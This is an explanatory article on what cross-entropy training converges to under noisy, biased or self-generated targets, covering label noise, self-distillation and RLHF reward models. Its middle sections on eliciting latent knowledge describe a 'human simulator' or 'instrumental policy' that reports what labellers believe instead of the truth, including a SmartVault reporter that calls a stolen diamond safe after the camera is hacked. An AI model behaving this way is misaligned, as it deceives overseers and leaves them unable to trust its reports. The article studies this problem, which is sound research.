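# Cross-entropy training with noisy, biased or self-generated targets: what training converges to

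## Cross-entropy, maximum likelihood and KL divergence

Cross-entropy is the loss function developers use to train most classifiers and language models. Each training example pairs an input with an output for the model to predict, such as a photograph with the category an annotator chose, a question with another model's answer, or the opening of a web page with the next word. The loss is high when the model gives that output a low probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The model's predictions therefore move towards the outputs in its training examples, even when the source of those outputs was mistaken.

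How far the mistakes carry over is less settled. Some models have reproduced their labellers' errors, while others have ended up more accurate than their labels. Models trained on their own outputs over many rounds have lost quality in some experiments and held steady or improved in others. These cases all use the same loss, so we start with its mathematics.

The textbook chapter *Cross-Entropy, KL Divergence, and Maximum Likelihood* traces maximum likelihood to a 1922 paper by Ronald Fisher, entropy to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication, and KL divergence to Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler in 1951. Neural-network researchers began using these ideas together in the late 1980s. The advantage of cross-entropy over squared error is that it strongly corrects a classifier that is confidently wrong, while squared error barely corrects it.

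### Targets and the target distribution

For an input x, the last layer of a classifier or language model computes one number, a logit, for every possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. These probabilities form the model's predicted distribution, q(y | x). A target, or label, is the output that a training example supplies for x, and the labeller is the person or model that produced it.

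Suppose that 100 annotators label one blurred photograph, and that 70 write "dog", 20 write "wolf" and 10 write "fox". The target distribution p(y | x) is the probability with which this source of labels gives each answer. If those shares are typical of the annotators, it is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for this photograph. Treating a photograph's label as random can seem odd at first. The Cambridge lecture notes *Probabilistic deep learning* give the example of a probabilist who says the label of a picture has a 92% chance of being "cat", and a normal person who objects that it just is a cat. Both can be right, because the probability describes how the picture is labelled, not which animal it shows.

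### Three objectives with the same minimum

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. If the examples are independent, the probability of all n labels is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the maximum where it was. Flipping the sign and dividing by n then gives

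average loss = −(1/n) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the average cross-entropy. Maximising the likelihood and minimising the cross-entropy are therefore the same operation, up to a sign and a constant factor.

The link to KL divergence takes one more step. As the number of labels grows, the law of large numbers brings the average close to its expected value, which for a single input is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

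Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the entropy of the targets, which measures how unpredictable the labels are. The second, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the labels follow p. This direction is called forward KL because the average is taken over the target distribution. Only the KL term depends on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The Stanford statistics lecture *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) uses the convexity of −log to prove that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

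Suppose a half-trained model gives the photograph a probability of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "fox". The sums below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Answer | Target p | Model q | −p log p | −p log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| wolf | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.241 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.230 | 0.161 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.802 | 0.887 |

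The entropy is 0.802 nats, the cross-entropy is 0.887, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.085. Over the 100 annotators' labels, the divergence adds up to about 8.5 nats, so the labels are roughly e^8.5 ≈ 5,000 times more probable under a model that matches their shares than under this one.

More training can remove the 0.085 but not the 0.802, which is the floor on the loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the loss of the best possible predictor. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same point with an omniscient algorithm, which is given the exact data-generating process and still has a loss above zero whenever the outcomes are random. The second paper divides the removable error into a part due to finite data and a part due to a finite number of parameters.

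### Why the minimum is not the most common answer

Cross-entropy penalises a model for being nearly certain of "dog" when 70 votes are for "dog" and 30 are for two other animals. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has a loss of 1.396 on this photograph, far worse than the half-trained model's, because three in ten labels fall on answers to which it gives a probability of only 0.01. If it gave "wolf" a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite.

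Gradient descent moves the model's predictions toward the label shares. For a softmax output, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. When an annotator's label is "dog", the target is 1 for "dog" and 0 for the rest, so the half-trained model's gradient is −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gradient descent raises the "dog" logit and lowers the others. A "wolf" label gives 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, which lowers the "dog" logit. Weighted by how often each label occurs, the gradients average to −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the half-trained model's predictions minus the target shares. The average gradient is zero only when the model predicts the shares themselves, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

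A soft label is a target that gives the full set of probabilities, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, instead of one chosen answer. Its gradient equals the mean gradient of the hundred separate votes. Many datasets have only one vote per input. Taken alone, such an example has its lowest loss when the model gives the label probability 1, even if the label is wrong, and a model large enough to memorise every example can reach that point. Such a model recovers the vote shares only to the extent that it treats similar photographs alike and so averages over their labels.

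The choice to favour the most common answer comes later, when someone uses the model. Drawing answers in proportion to the learned probabilities would match a new annotator 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), whereas always taking the most likely answer would match 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature moves from the first method towards the second. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so at temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "dog" approaches 1. A model can therefore learn the labellers' full range of answers but, at a low temperature, almost always give the most common one.

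A model at the minimum is also calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its answers agree with the labels. Across all the inputs where such a model gives "dog" 70%, the labellers wrote "dog" 70% of the time. The loss guarantees only this agreement with the labels, so the model can be badly calibrated against the facts if the labellers are consistently wrong. The guarantee also doesn't extend to inputs unlike the training data. *Probabilistic deep learning* gives the well-known example of a network that labelled a photograph "panda" with probability 57.7%, then "gibbon" with probability 99.3% after researchers added a faint pattern of carefully chosen noise. The notes also warn against reading such numbers as confidence, since three heads in four tosses and three million in four million both give an estimate of 3/4, but only the second deserves much trust.

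### When the model cannot represent the target distribution

So far the model could represent any distribution. Real models can't, and the identity determines which of the distributions they can represent gives the lowest loss. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of photograph. Annotators write "dog" for 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The model must give "dog" the same probability for both kinds, and its average loss is lowest when that probability is 60%, the mean of the two rates.

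At that point the loss is 0.673 nats. Unpredictability in the annotators' labels accounts for 0.468 of it, and the remaining 0.205 is divergence that more data will not remove. The compromise depends on the mix of inputs. If the first kind were three times as common as the second, the model would settle at 75%. Its answer of 60% is calibrated overall, since the annotators wrote "dog" for 60% of the photographs, but it is 30 points off for each kind.

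According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Peter Huber proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood still converges when the model is wrong, or "misspecified", and Hirotugu Akaike observed five years later that it converges to the point that minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. Halbert White developed the theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), showing that the estimate has a well-defined limit, which may differ from the quantity the analyst wanted to know. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same limit for models that predict an output from an input, which is the case that matters here.

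Stanford's lecture describes the limit as a projection, in which maximum likelihood finds the distribution closest to the data's in forward KL among all those the model can express. This projection can lose a lot of information. When the lecture fits an exponential distribution, the fitted rate is 1 divided by the data's average, whatever the real shape of the data, so the fit reproduces the mean and discards everything else.

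Neural networks do not meet all of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a single best parameter value, but many different settings of a network's weights produce identical predictions. It also concerns the lowest point of the loss, and gradient descent may stop somewhere else. For a large network, the projection is best read as the distribution towards which the loss pushes the predictions, and experiments are needed to show how close training gets to it.

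### Forward and reverse KL

Which model is closest to the targets depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the labellers' answers, while reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the model's own. Forward KL is therefore large when the model gives little probability to an answer that labellers often give, and reverse KL is large when the model often gives an answer that labellers rarely give. If a model can match its targets exactly, the same model minimises both, since both are then zero.

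They part when it cannot. Suppose that labellers estimate the age of a building, and that half of them cluster around 30 years and half around 90, each group with a standard deviation of 10. The model can express only a single bell curve. Forward KL favours a wide one that covers both groups, with its centre at 60 years and a standard deviation of about 32. Reverse KL favours a narrow one that sits on either group and ignores the other. The divergences in nats are approximately these:

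| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve, centre 60, standard deviation 32 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve, centre 90, standard deviation 10 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The wide curve peaks at 60 years, an age that hardly any labeller proposed, and puts about 28 times as much probability density there as the labellers did. The narrow curve gives plausible answers but leaves out half of the labellers' opinions. Cross-entropy training produces the wide curve, so a model too weak to represent a disagreement tends to spread its probability over the whole range, including the gap in the middle. Reverse KL is harder to use with human labellers because it requires the target probability of whatever the model produces, which another model can provide but a person who supplies one answer does not.

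### Next-token prediction

A language model is a classifier whose categories are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. The input is the text so far, and the target is the next token the writer used, so nobody has to label the data separately. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-likelihood is again a sum and the loss is again an average of −log q.

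In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) consider a model that predicts the next token from the previous n tokens. Its minimum loss is the conditional entropy of the next token given those n tokens. This minimum falls as n grows, because a longer context leaves fewer plausible continuations. Measuring it directly would require counting every context, which is impossible, so they trained models on more and more text and treated each model's loss as an upper bound. In their fits, the part of the minimum that more context can remove shrinks as a power of context length, with an exponent of 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories, and 0.265 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Doubling the context therefore removes about a fifth of that part for TinyStories and a sixth for WikiText.

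An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), applied the identity to images, video and mathematics problems. As models grew, the loss fell along a power law towards a constant. The paper interprets the constant as an estimate of the entropy of the data and the shrinking remainder as the forward KL between the data and the model.

AI companies now publish this quantity as a measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy in nats. (The half-trained model above has a perplexity of about 2.4, as if it were choosing among 2.4 equally likely animals.) Pachocki released OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and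 Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The measure covers only part of a modern model's training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

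### The targets and the truth

Papers in this field often call p "the true distribution", which is easy to misread. The 2020 scaling paper writes its loss as the entropy of "True" plus the divergence between "True" and "Model". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a later book by White, describes a misspecified estimate as converging to the best approximation to the truth. In both cases, the truth is the process that generated the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset, so the loss floor that Cagnetta and colleagues estimated for it is a measure of how unpredictable those two models' prose is. A lower loss on OpenAI's code means that the model better predicts what the code contains, including its bugs.

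With labelled data, the process includes every decision about how to collect the labels. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) describes ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the product of a list of categories, a set of search queries, an annotation procedure and a quality-control rule. A different annotation procedure would have produced different label noise, so every model trained on the collection would have approached a different p.

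Suppose the animal in the blurred photograph was a wolf. The entropy of the labels is still 0.802, the gradient is still zero at predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the best attainable model still gives "dog" 70%. The loss is computed from the annotators' labels, so the animal's true species affects the result only through its influence on those labels.

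## The view that training reproduces the labeller, errors included

On one view, the result for the wolf photograph holds in general, and a model trained on a person's answers learns to imitate that person, mistakes included. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, applies this view to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example answers. It concludes that such a model "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator".

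This view holds better for some kinds of mistake than for others. It is only half true of careless slips, the easiest kind to analyse.

### The table of error rates

Suppose that every photograph shows a dog, a wolf or a fox, and that hurried annotators choose a wrong animal 40% of the time, split evenly between the two wrong answers. A table of error rates describes what they do:

| True animal | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "wolf" | Labelled "fox" |
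|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| wolf | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| fox | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

To get the target distribution for a photograph, multiply each row by the probability that the photograph shows that animal, then add up the columns. If T(i, j) is the entry for true animal i and label j, then

P(label = j | x) = Σᵢ P(truth = i | x) T(i, j)

For a photograph that certainly shows a wolf, only the middle row applies, so cross-entropy training converges to 0.6 for "wolf" and 0.2 for each of the others. If the photograph is ambiguous, with true probabilities of 0.5 for a wolf, 0.3 for a dog and 0.2 for a fox, the model learns 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 respectively.

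Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, analysed errors of this kind. In their model, wrong labels fall evenly on the other answers, but the error rate ω can differ from one input to the next. With K possible answers, an answer whose true probability is g has a learned probability of

(1 − ωK/(K − 1)) g + ω/(K − 1)

which for the hurried annotators is 0.4g + 0.2. A higher g always gives a higher result, so the answers stay in the same order. Olmin and Lindsten's first proposition follows: a model that picks its most probable answer makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. This needs an error rate below (K − 1)/K, or two-thirds when there are three answers. At two-thirds, every row of the table is the same and the labels carry no information about the animal.

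Noisy labels do distort the learned probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten prove that the learned distribution has higher entropy on average than the true one. For the unmistakable wolf, entropy rises from zero to 0.95 nats, which becomes the lowest loss the model can reach. They also prove that the learned distribution is not calibrated against the true answers. On clear photographs, for example, the model gives its top answer a probability of 60%, although that answer is always right.

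In one experiment, a small network was trained to separate two classes of points after a fifth of the labels had been flipped. Training was stopped early to keep the network from memorising the wrong labels. It classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels. Its predictions were clearly less certain, though, so measuring only accuracy would have made the noise seem almost harmless.

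A model can outperform its demonstrator when the demonstrator's errors are careless slips. The hurried annotators are right 60% of the time. A model trained on their labels learns their error rate, but it is right on every clear photograph if it always gives its most likely answer.

Label errors can change the model's top answer when annotators mislabel one class more often than the other. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (Gish, Silovsky and colleagues, 2019) worked out the case of two answers with unequal error rates. If annotators label 40% of wolves "dog" but only 10% of dogs "wolf", and p is the true probability of a wolf, the model learns a probability of 0.5p + 0.1 for "wolf". For a photograph with a 70% true probability of showing a wolf, the model learns 45%, so its top answer is "dog". The true probability must exceed 80% before the model prefers "wolf".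 Someone who knew both error rates could correct the decisions by lowering the cut-off for "wolf" from 50% to 35%, but the cross-entropy loss does not include this correction.

Equal error rates don't change the top answer, even when they are very high. Gish and colleagues give the example of annotators who mislabel 49% of each class. The learned probability then runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, but it stays on the same side of one half as the true probability. Converting the learned probability back into the true one multiplies any estimation error by 50, so the model needs very many labels before its top answer is reliable.

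Suppose that annotators label 60% of wolves "dog". Even for a clear photograph of a wolf, the model learns a 40% probability of "wolf", so its top prediction is "dog". More labels from the same annotators only make the 40% estimate more precise. The strongest argument for the view concerns errors like these, which follow a pattern that the model can learn from the photograph.

### Why predicting the labeller can beat telling the truth

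Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument in 2021 for models trained on people's answers to questions about the world. Such a model could do well in training by working out what is true and reporting it, which is the honest policy. It could also do well by predicting what a person would answer. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy, because it gives true answers only as a means to a low loss. The two policies give the same answers when people are right, but the instrumental policy fits the labels better when people make mistakes that the model can predict.

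A model that predicts the labellers' answers, errors included, can have a lower loss than one that usually predicts the truth. Suppose a popular misconception leads labellers to the wrong answer on some yes-or-no questions 70% of the time. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% has an average loss on their labels of −0.3 log 0.9 − 0.7 log 0.1, or 1.64 nats. A model that matches the labellers gives the true answer a probability of 30% and has an average loss of 0.61 nats.

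| Probability given to the true answer | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 30%, matching the labellers | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.64 |
| 99% | 3.23 |

A model that reports its actual estimate of the truth therefore has a higher loss on these questions the more accurate that estimate is. Answering 50% instead would lower its loss by almost a nat.

Such questions can be rare. If they make up 1,000 of a million training examples, the total gap between 90% honesty and imitation is about 1,030 nats. Suppose training initially favours the honest policy because it is simpler, and treat training as Bayesian inference in which each extra bit needed to describe a policy halves its prior probability. If the honest policy is 1,000 bits shorter, its initial advantage is 693 nats, and about 670 of these questions are enough to cancel it. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the figure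 doesn't predict when a real network would switch. But a growing dataset can always outweigh a fixed preference, as long as the new data keeps including predictable mistakes.

Unpredictable mistakes have no such effect. If labellers make mistakes on a random 10% of questions, a model that assigns 90% probability to the correct answer on every question has the lowest possible loss. A perfect model of the labellers would make the same predictions.

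Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, describes a trainer who marks a long list of answers as true or false and gets one wrong. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but the rule "say what the questioner believes" still does. In the post's imagined conversation, the model correctly answers that nothing happens when you break a mirror, because the questioner isn't superstitious. When the questioner then asks for a superintelligent insight, the model replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems, because the questioner believes that too.

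One mislabelled answer would not have this effect on a real network, because training can leave a few examples poorly fitted. Training favours the blog post's rule only when the fit has to be exact, or when there are enough errors for their pattern to matter.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, turns the argument into a more concrete problem. It describes a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter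 on people's answers, using only cases simple enough for people to be confident.

Christiano and colleagues consider two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and converts it into human terms. The predictor might, for instance, store what occupies each point in space. The translator would find the point that contains the diamond and report that the diamond is inside the vault, or in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* looks only at the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that conclusion. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when the camera shows the diamond in place:

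| What happened | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Yes | No |

The SmartVault chooses its actions by searching for plans with good predicted results. If its reporter is a human simulator, a plan that hacks the camera can look as good as one that protects the diamond.

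Any predictable mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator, for the reason given above. If the answers contain no mistakes, the two reporters answer every training question identically and have the same loss. Which one training produces then depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the deeper problem, because better labels do not solve it.

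The bias could favour the human simulator, because a predictor that already models the people in the scenes it predicts can do most of what simulating them requires. Christiano's follow-up post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, argues that copying people might be simpler even if the predictor doesn't already model them. An AI system might represent the world in terms of small parts that come together and separate, where people see solid objects, or it might sort plants in a way that has no category for "tree". An honest reporter needs a translation from the system's description to the human one, and that translation could be very complicated. A human simulator needs only the human description and the rules by which people draw conclusions from what they see. Christiano does not put much weight on this argument, writing that it "just doesn't feel that solid".

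Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a version of both results. In their model, an evaluator rewards an agent for giving the answer that the evaluator thinks most likely. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then every "robustly capable" agent reports what the evaluator believes instead of what the agent believes. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reports the evaluator's beliefs. Their example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the questions "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers in training, but different answers later, on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

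The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The theorem about learnable mistakes covers only robustly capable agents, which behave optimally under every change in their environment. No real network does this, so the theorem does not apply to a network that has failed to learn the evaluator's mistakes. The theorem about perfect feedback assumes that the training method favours no robustly capable agent over another. It shows that such a method can go wrong, but not how often. Anyone who believes that training naturally favours honest answers rejects this assumption, and can therefore accept the proof without being pessimistic about training.

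### The optimistic reply

Christiano and colleagues find that belief plausible at first sight, because the predictor has to understand a situation to predict it, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. They are also fairly optimistic about mistakes in the labels. They report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expects that the best classifier of the training answers will always depend on the person who gave them, at least for a sufficiently powerful AI. They reply that if perfect data would produce an honest reporter, data with few enough mistakes would too. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. In the Bayesian calculation above, a preference worth 693 nats would remain after several hundred questions whose answers contain a common misconception.

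They suggest several ways to stay within this margin:

- Stop rewarding exact imitation. Cross-entropy on people's answers penalises an honest reporter even for phrasing a true answer differently from the labeller. Developers could instead show people two answers and penalise one only when people are confident that it is worse.
- Train another AI system to point out how a person might be mistaken, so that the person withholds judgement in doubtful cases. With a billion training examples, the goal would be an error rate of around one in a billion.
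- Look for the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulating people, then relabel them more carefully or discard them.

None of these measures requires perfect labels. A labeller can miss a chair hidden behind a sofa without favouring the human simulator, provided that the model can't predict when labellers will miss hidden chairs. But a more capable model can predict more of the labellers' mistakes, so a dataset that is clean enough for today's model may not be clean enough for its successor. Christiano and colleagues argue for these measures without testing them. They also acknowledge a gap in their first suggestion, which is that people can rarely say with confidence that one forecast is worse than another. For example, if a forecast gives the diamond only a 10% chance of staying in the vault and it stays, it is hard to say whether the forecast was a mistake.

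The case with perfect labels has been harder. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it described a counterexample to each main family of ideas. One idea was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. For example, thieves might put a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator then switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps answering "stolen". The penalty fails if the predictor represents the world in sentences, because adding the word "not" is a tiny change in the text but a large change in the world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

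*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, written after joint work with Christiano, identifies numerous problems with Christiano's own proposal for honest answers and offers patches for some of them. The follow-up post on mismatched world models gives two further reasons for hope. The translation between the two descriptions may turn out to be simple, or AI assistants could gather observations so elaborately that simulating a person who had seen them would be harder than telling the truth. Christiano doubts that the second possibility would give honesty more than a modest advantage, since a simulator could skip most of the details.

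### When correct demonstrations mislead

A model trained to imitate correct answers can still give wrong ones. Suppose a shop trains a model on chats in which its staff told customers when their parcels would arrive. The staff looked up each parcel in a tracking system that isn't included in the chat logs, so their answers were correct and confident. Given only the chat, all five weekdays are equally likely. The model's loss is lowest, at log 5 (1.61 nats), when it gives each day a probability of 20%. The staff never wrote "I don't know", so the model with the lowest loss gives that reply a probability of zero, even though it would be the honest one. The model instead names a day in the staff's confident tone and is wrong four times in five.

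In general, if r is the information that only the demonstrator has, the best prediction is the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over everything r could be:

q(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Sampling an answer from this average amounts to inventing a tracking record, with realistic odds, and replying as if it were real. The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since "Thursday" has a probability of 20% and is right a fifth of the time. But the customer sees only the statement that the parcel will come on Thursday.

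The same mismatch affects how often a model uses outside help. Experienced staff rarely need to look up a product, so a model that imitates them rarely looks one up either, even when it lacks the information. If a model is instead better at arithmetic than its demonstrators, it will still use a calculator as often as they did, which wastes effort. If it can detect evidence they overlooked, its loss will be lower if it does not use that evidence.

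Developers can fix the parcel model by adding the tracking record to its input, but they have to know that the staff were using it. They can't learn this from the loss, because missing information raises the lowest achievable loss in the same way as ordinary unpredictability.

Researchers now meet this problem when they train models to reason. Self-distillation trains a model on targets from a copy of itself. In one form, the copy acts as a teacher and is given a worked solution that the student cannot see. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the solution helps a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Starting from partial solutions on which the student had failed, the teacher reached a correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. With an unrelated solution the teacher reached only 32%, so the gain came from the solution's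 content. With just the final answer it reached 61%, and with the written reasoning but no answer, 51%.

A student that minimises forward KL to this teacher converges to the teacher's distribution averaged over the solutions the student can't see, as in the parcel example. The paper proves that training can't remove the remaining divergence. It also predicts that training can make the student more uncertain where the teacher's advantage is largest.

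*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on this kind of training, calls the resulting loss of performance an "imitation gap". A teacher that already has the answer can skip a stage of reasoning without doing worse, and the student can learn to skip it too, even though it needs that stage when it works alone. The review attributes the gap to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself, and ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

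*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) cites two studies of better-informed teachers. Kim and colleagues found that such teachers can suppress the student's uncertainty and weaken its reasoning on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Harne and colleagues found that they can penalise exploratory steps, which lowers the student's loss without making its answers more accurate. Suppressed uncertainty can be compatible with the prediction that students become more uncertain. The parcel model, for example, spreads its probabilities across five days even though its sentences never express doubt.

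## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree or share a bias

Recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, so developers also train models on people's judgements of existing answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

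The reward model is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, using the raters' choices as targets. Raters want different things, but the reward model has to combine all their choices into one score per answer.

### From choices to scores

The usual method relies on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

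P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward model scores two responses, A and B, and the gap between their scores is the logit of a two-way classifier. Equal scores give a 50% predicted probability that a rater chooses A, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Training moves this probability towards the share of raters who chose A. If 60% choose A and 40% choose B, the gap converges to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

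The gap in reward does not depend on how strongly the raters feel. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to each of 60 raters and 10 points less to each of the other 40. B is better by 3.4 points per person on average, but A still scores 0.405 higher. The gap would also be 0.405 if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each chose A six times in ten.

### Several answers and the average win rate

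With more than two answers, a reward model can give the highest score to one answer even though most raters prefer another. Suppose raters compare three answers, each pair equally often. Of these raters, 55% rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, and C averages 22.5%. If A's score is set to 0, the fit gives B 0.53 and C −0.99, so B scores highest although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

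The reason lies in the gradient. Training raises an answer's score whenever the model predicts too few wins for it, and stops when each answer's predicted total matches its actual total. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of the average win rates. The individual comparisons need not match:

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
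|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Three scores have only two independent gaps between them, too few to reproduce these three percentages. The fit is therefore a compromise, as it was for the classifier that could not tell two kinds of photograph apart. If raters had compared only A and B, A's score would have been 0.20 higher than B's. Adding C changes the winner, even though every rater prefers B to C.

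Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model's scores rank answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count, whatever the "hidden context". Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

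Ranking answers by win rate normally gives the same order as ranking them by average value to raters if hidden context adds random variation of the same kind to every answer's value, independently for each answer. The two orders can differ when some answers matter far more to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which benefits most customers slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

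They also tested the theorem on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Higher options are worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so the average value still equals the number. But an option worth 0.9 on average wins only half its comparisons, while one that everyone values at 0.5 wins 60%. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates. In another theorem, they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

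Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the three-answer example, the 55% who rank A first could pretend to prefer C to B. A would then win with an average of 55%, compared with 50% for C and 45% for B.

### How much average benefit the scores can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average benefit users can lose. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations of users. If the distortion is 2, the average benefit could be as low as half of what was possible.

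In their model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number β sets how consistently users choose the answer they value more. If they pick an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 in 1% of cases, β is about 4.6. This assumption makes the problem easier than in the examples above, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently, so their choices provide some information about how strong their preferences are.

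Pairwise comparisons do not reveal enough to identify the answer with the highest average value. Suppose 5% of users value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95% value A at 0 and the others at about 0.0225. A is then worth 0.05 per user on average, and each other answer about 0.021. But at β = 4.6, every comparison splits 50:50. When A is compared with another answer, the minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses almost at random, with a slight lean toward the other answer that offsets the minority's votes. If each user supplies one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes A from the other answers.

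The table below gives approximate bounds for large β with unlimited comparisons. The last column applies when developers limit the KL divergence between the final model and the starting model, as they usually do.

| Method | Distortion with no limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | at least β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |

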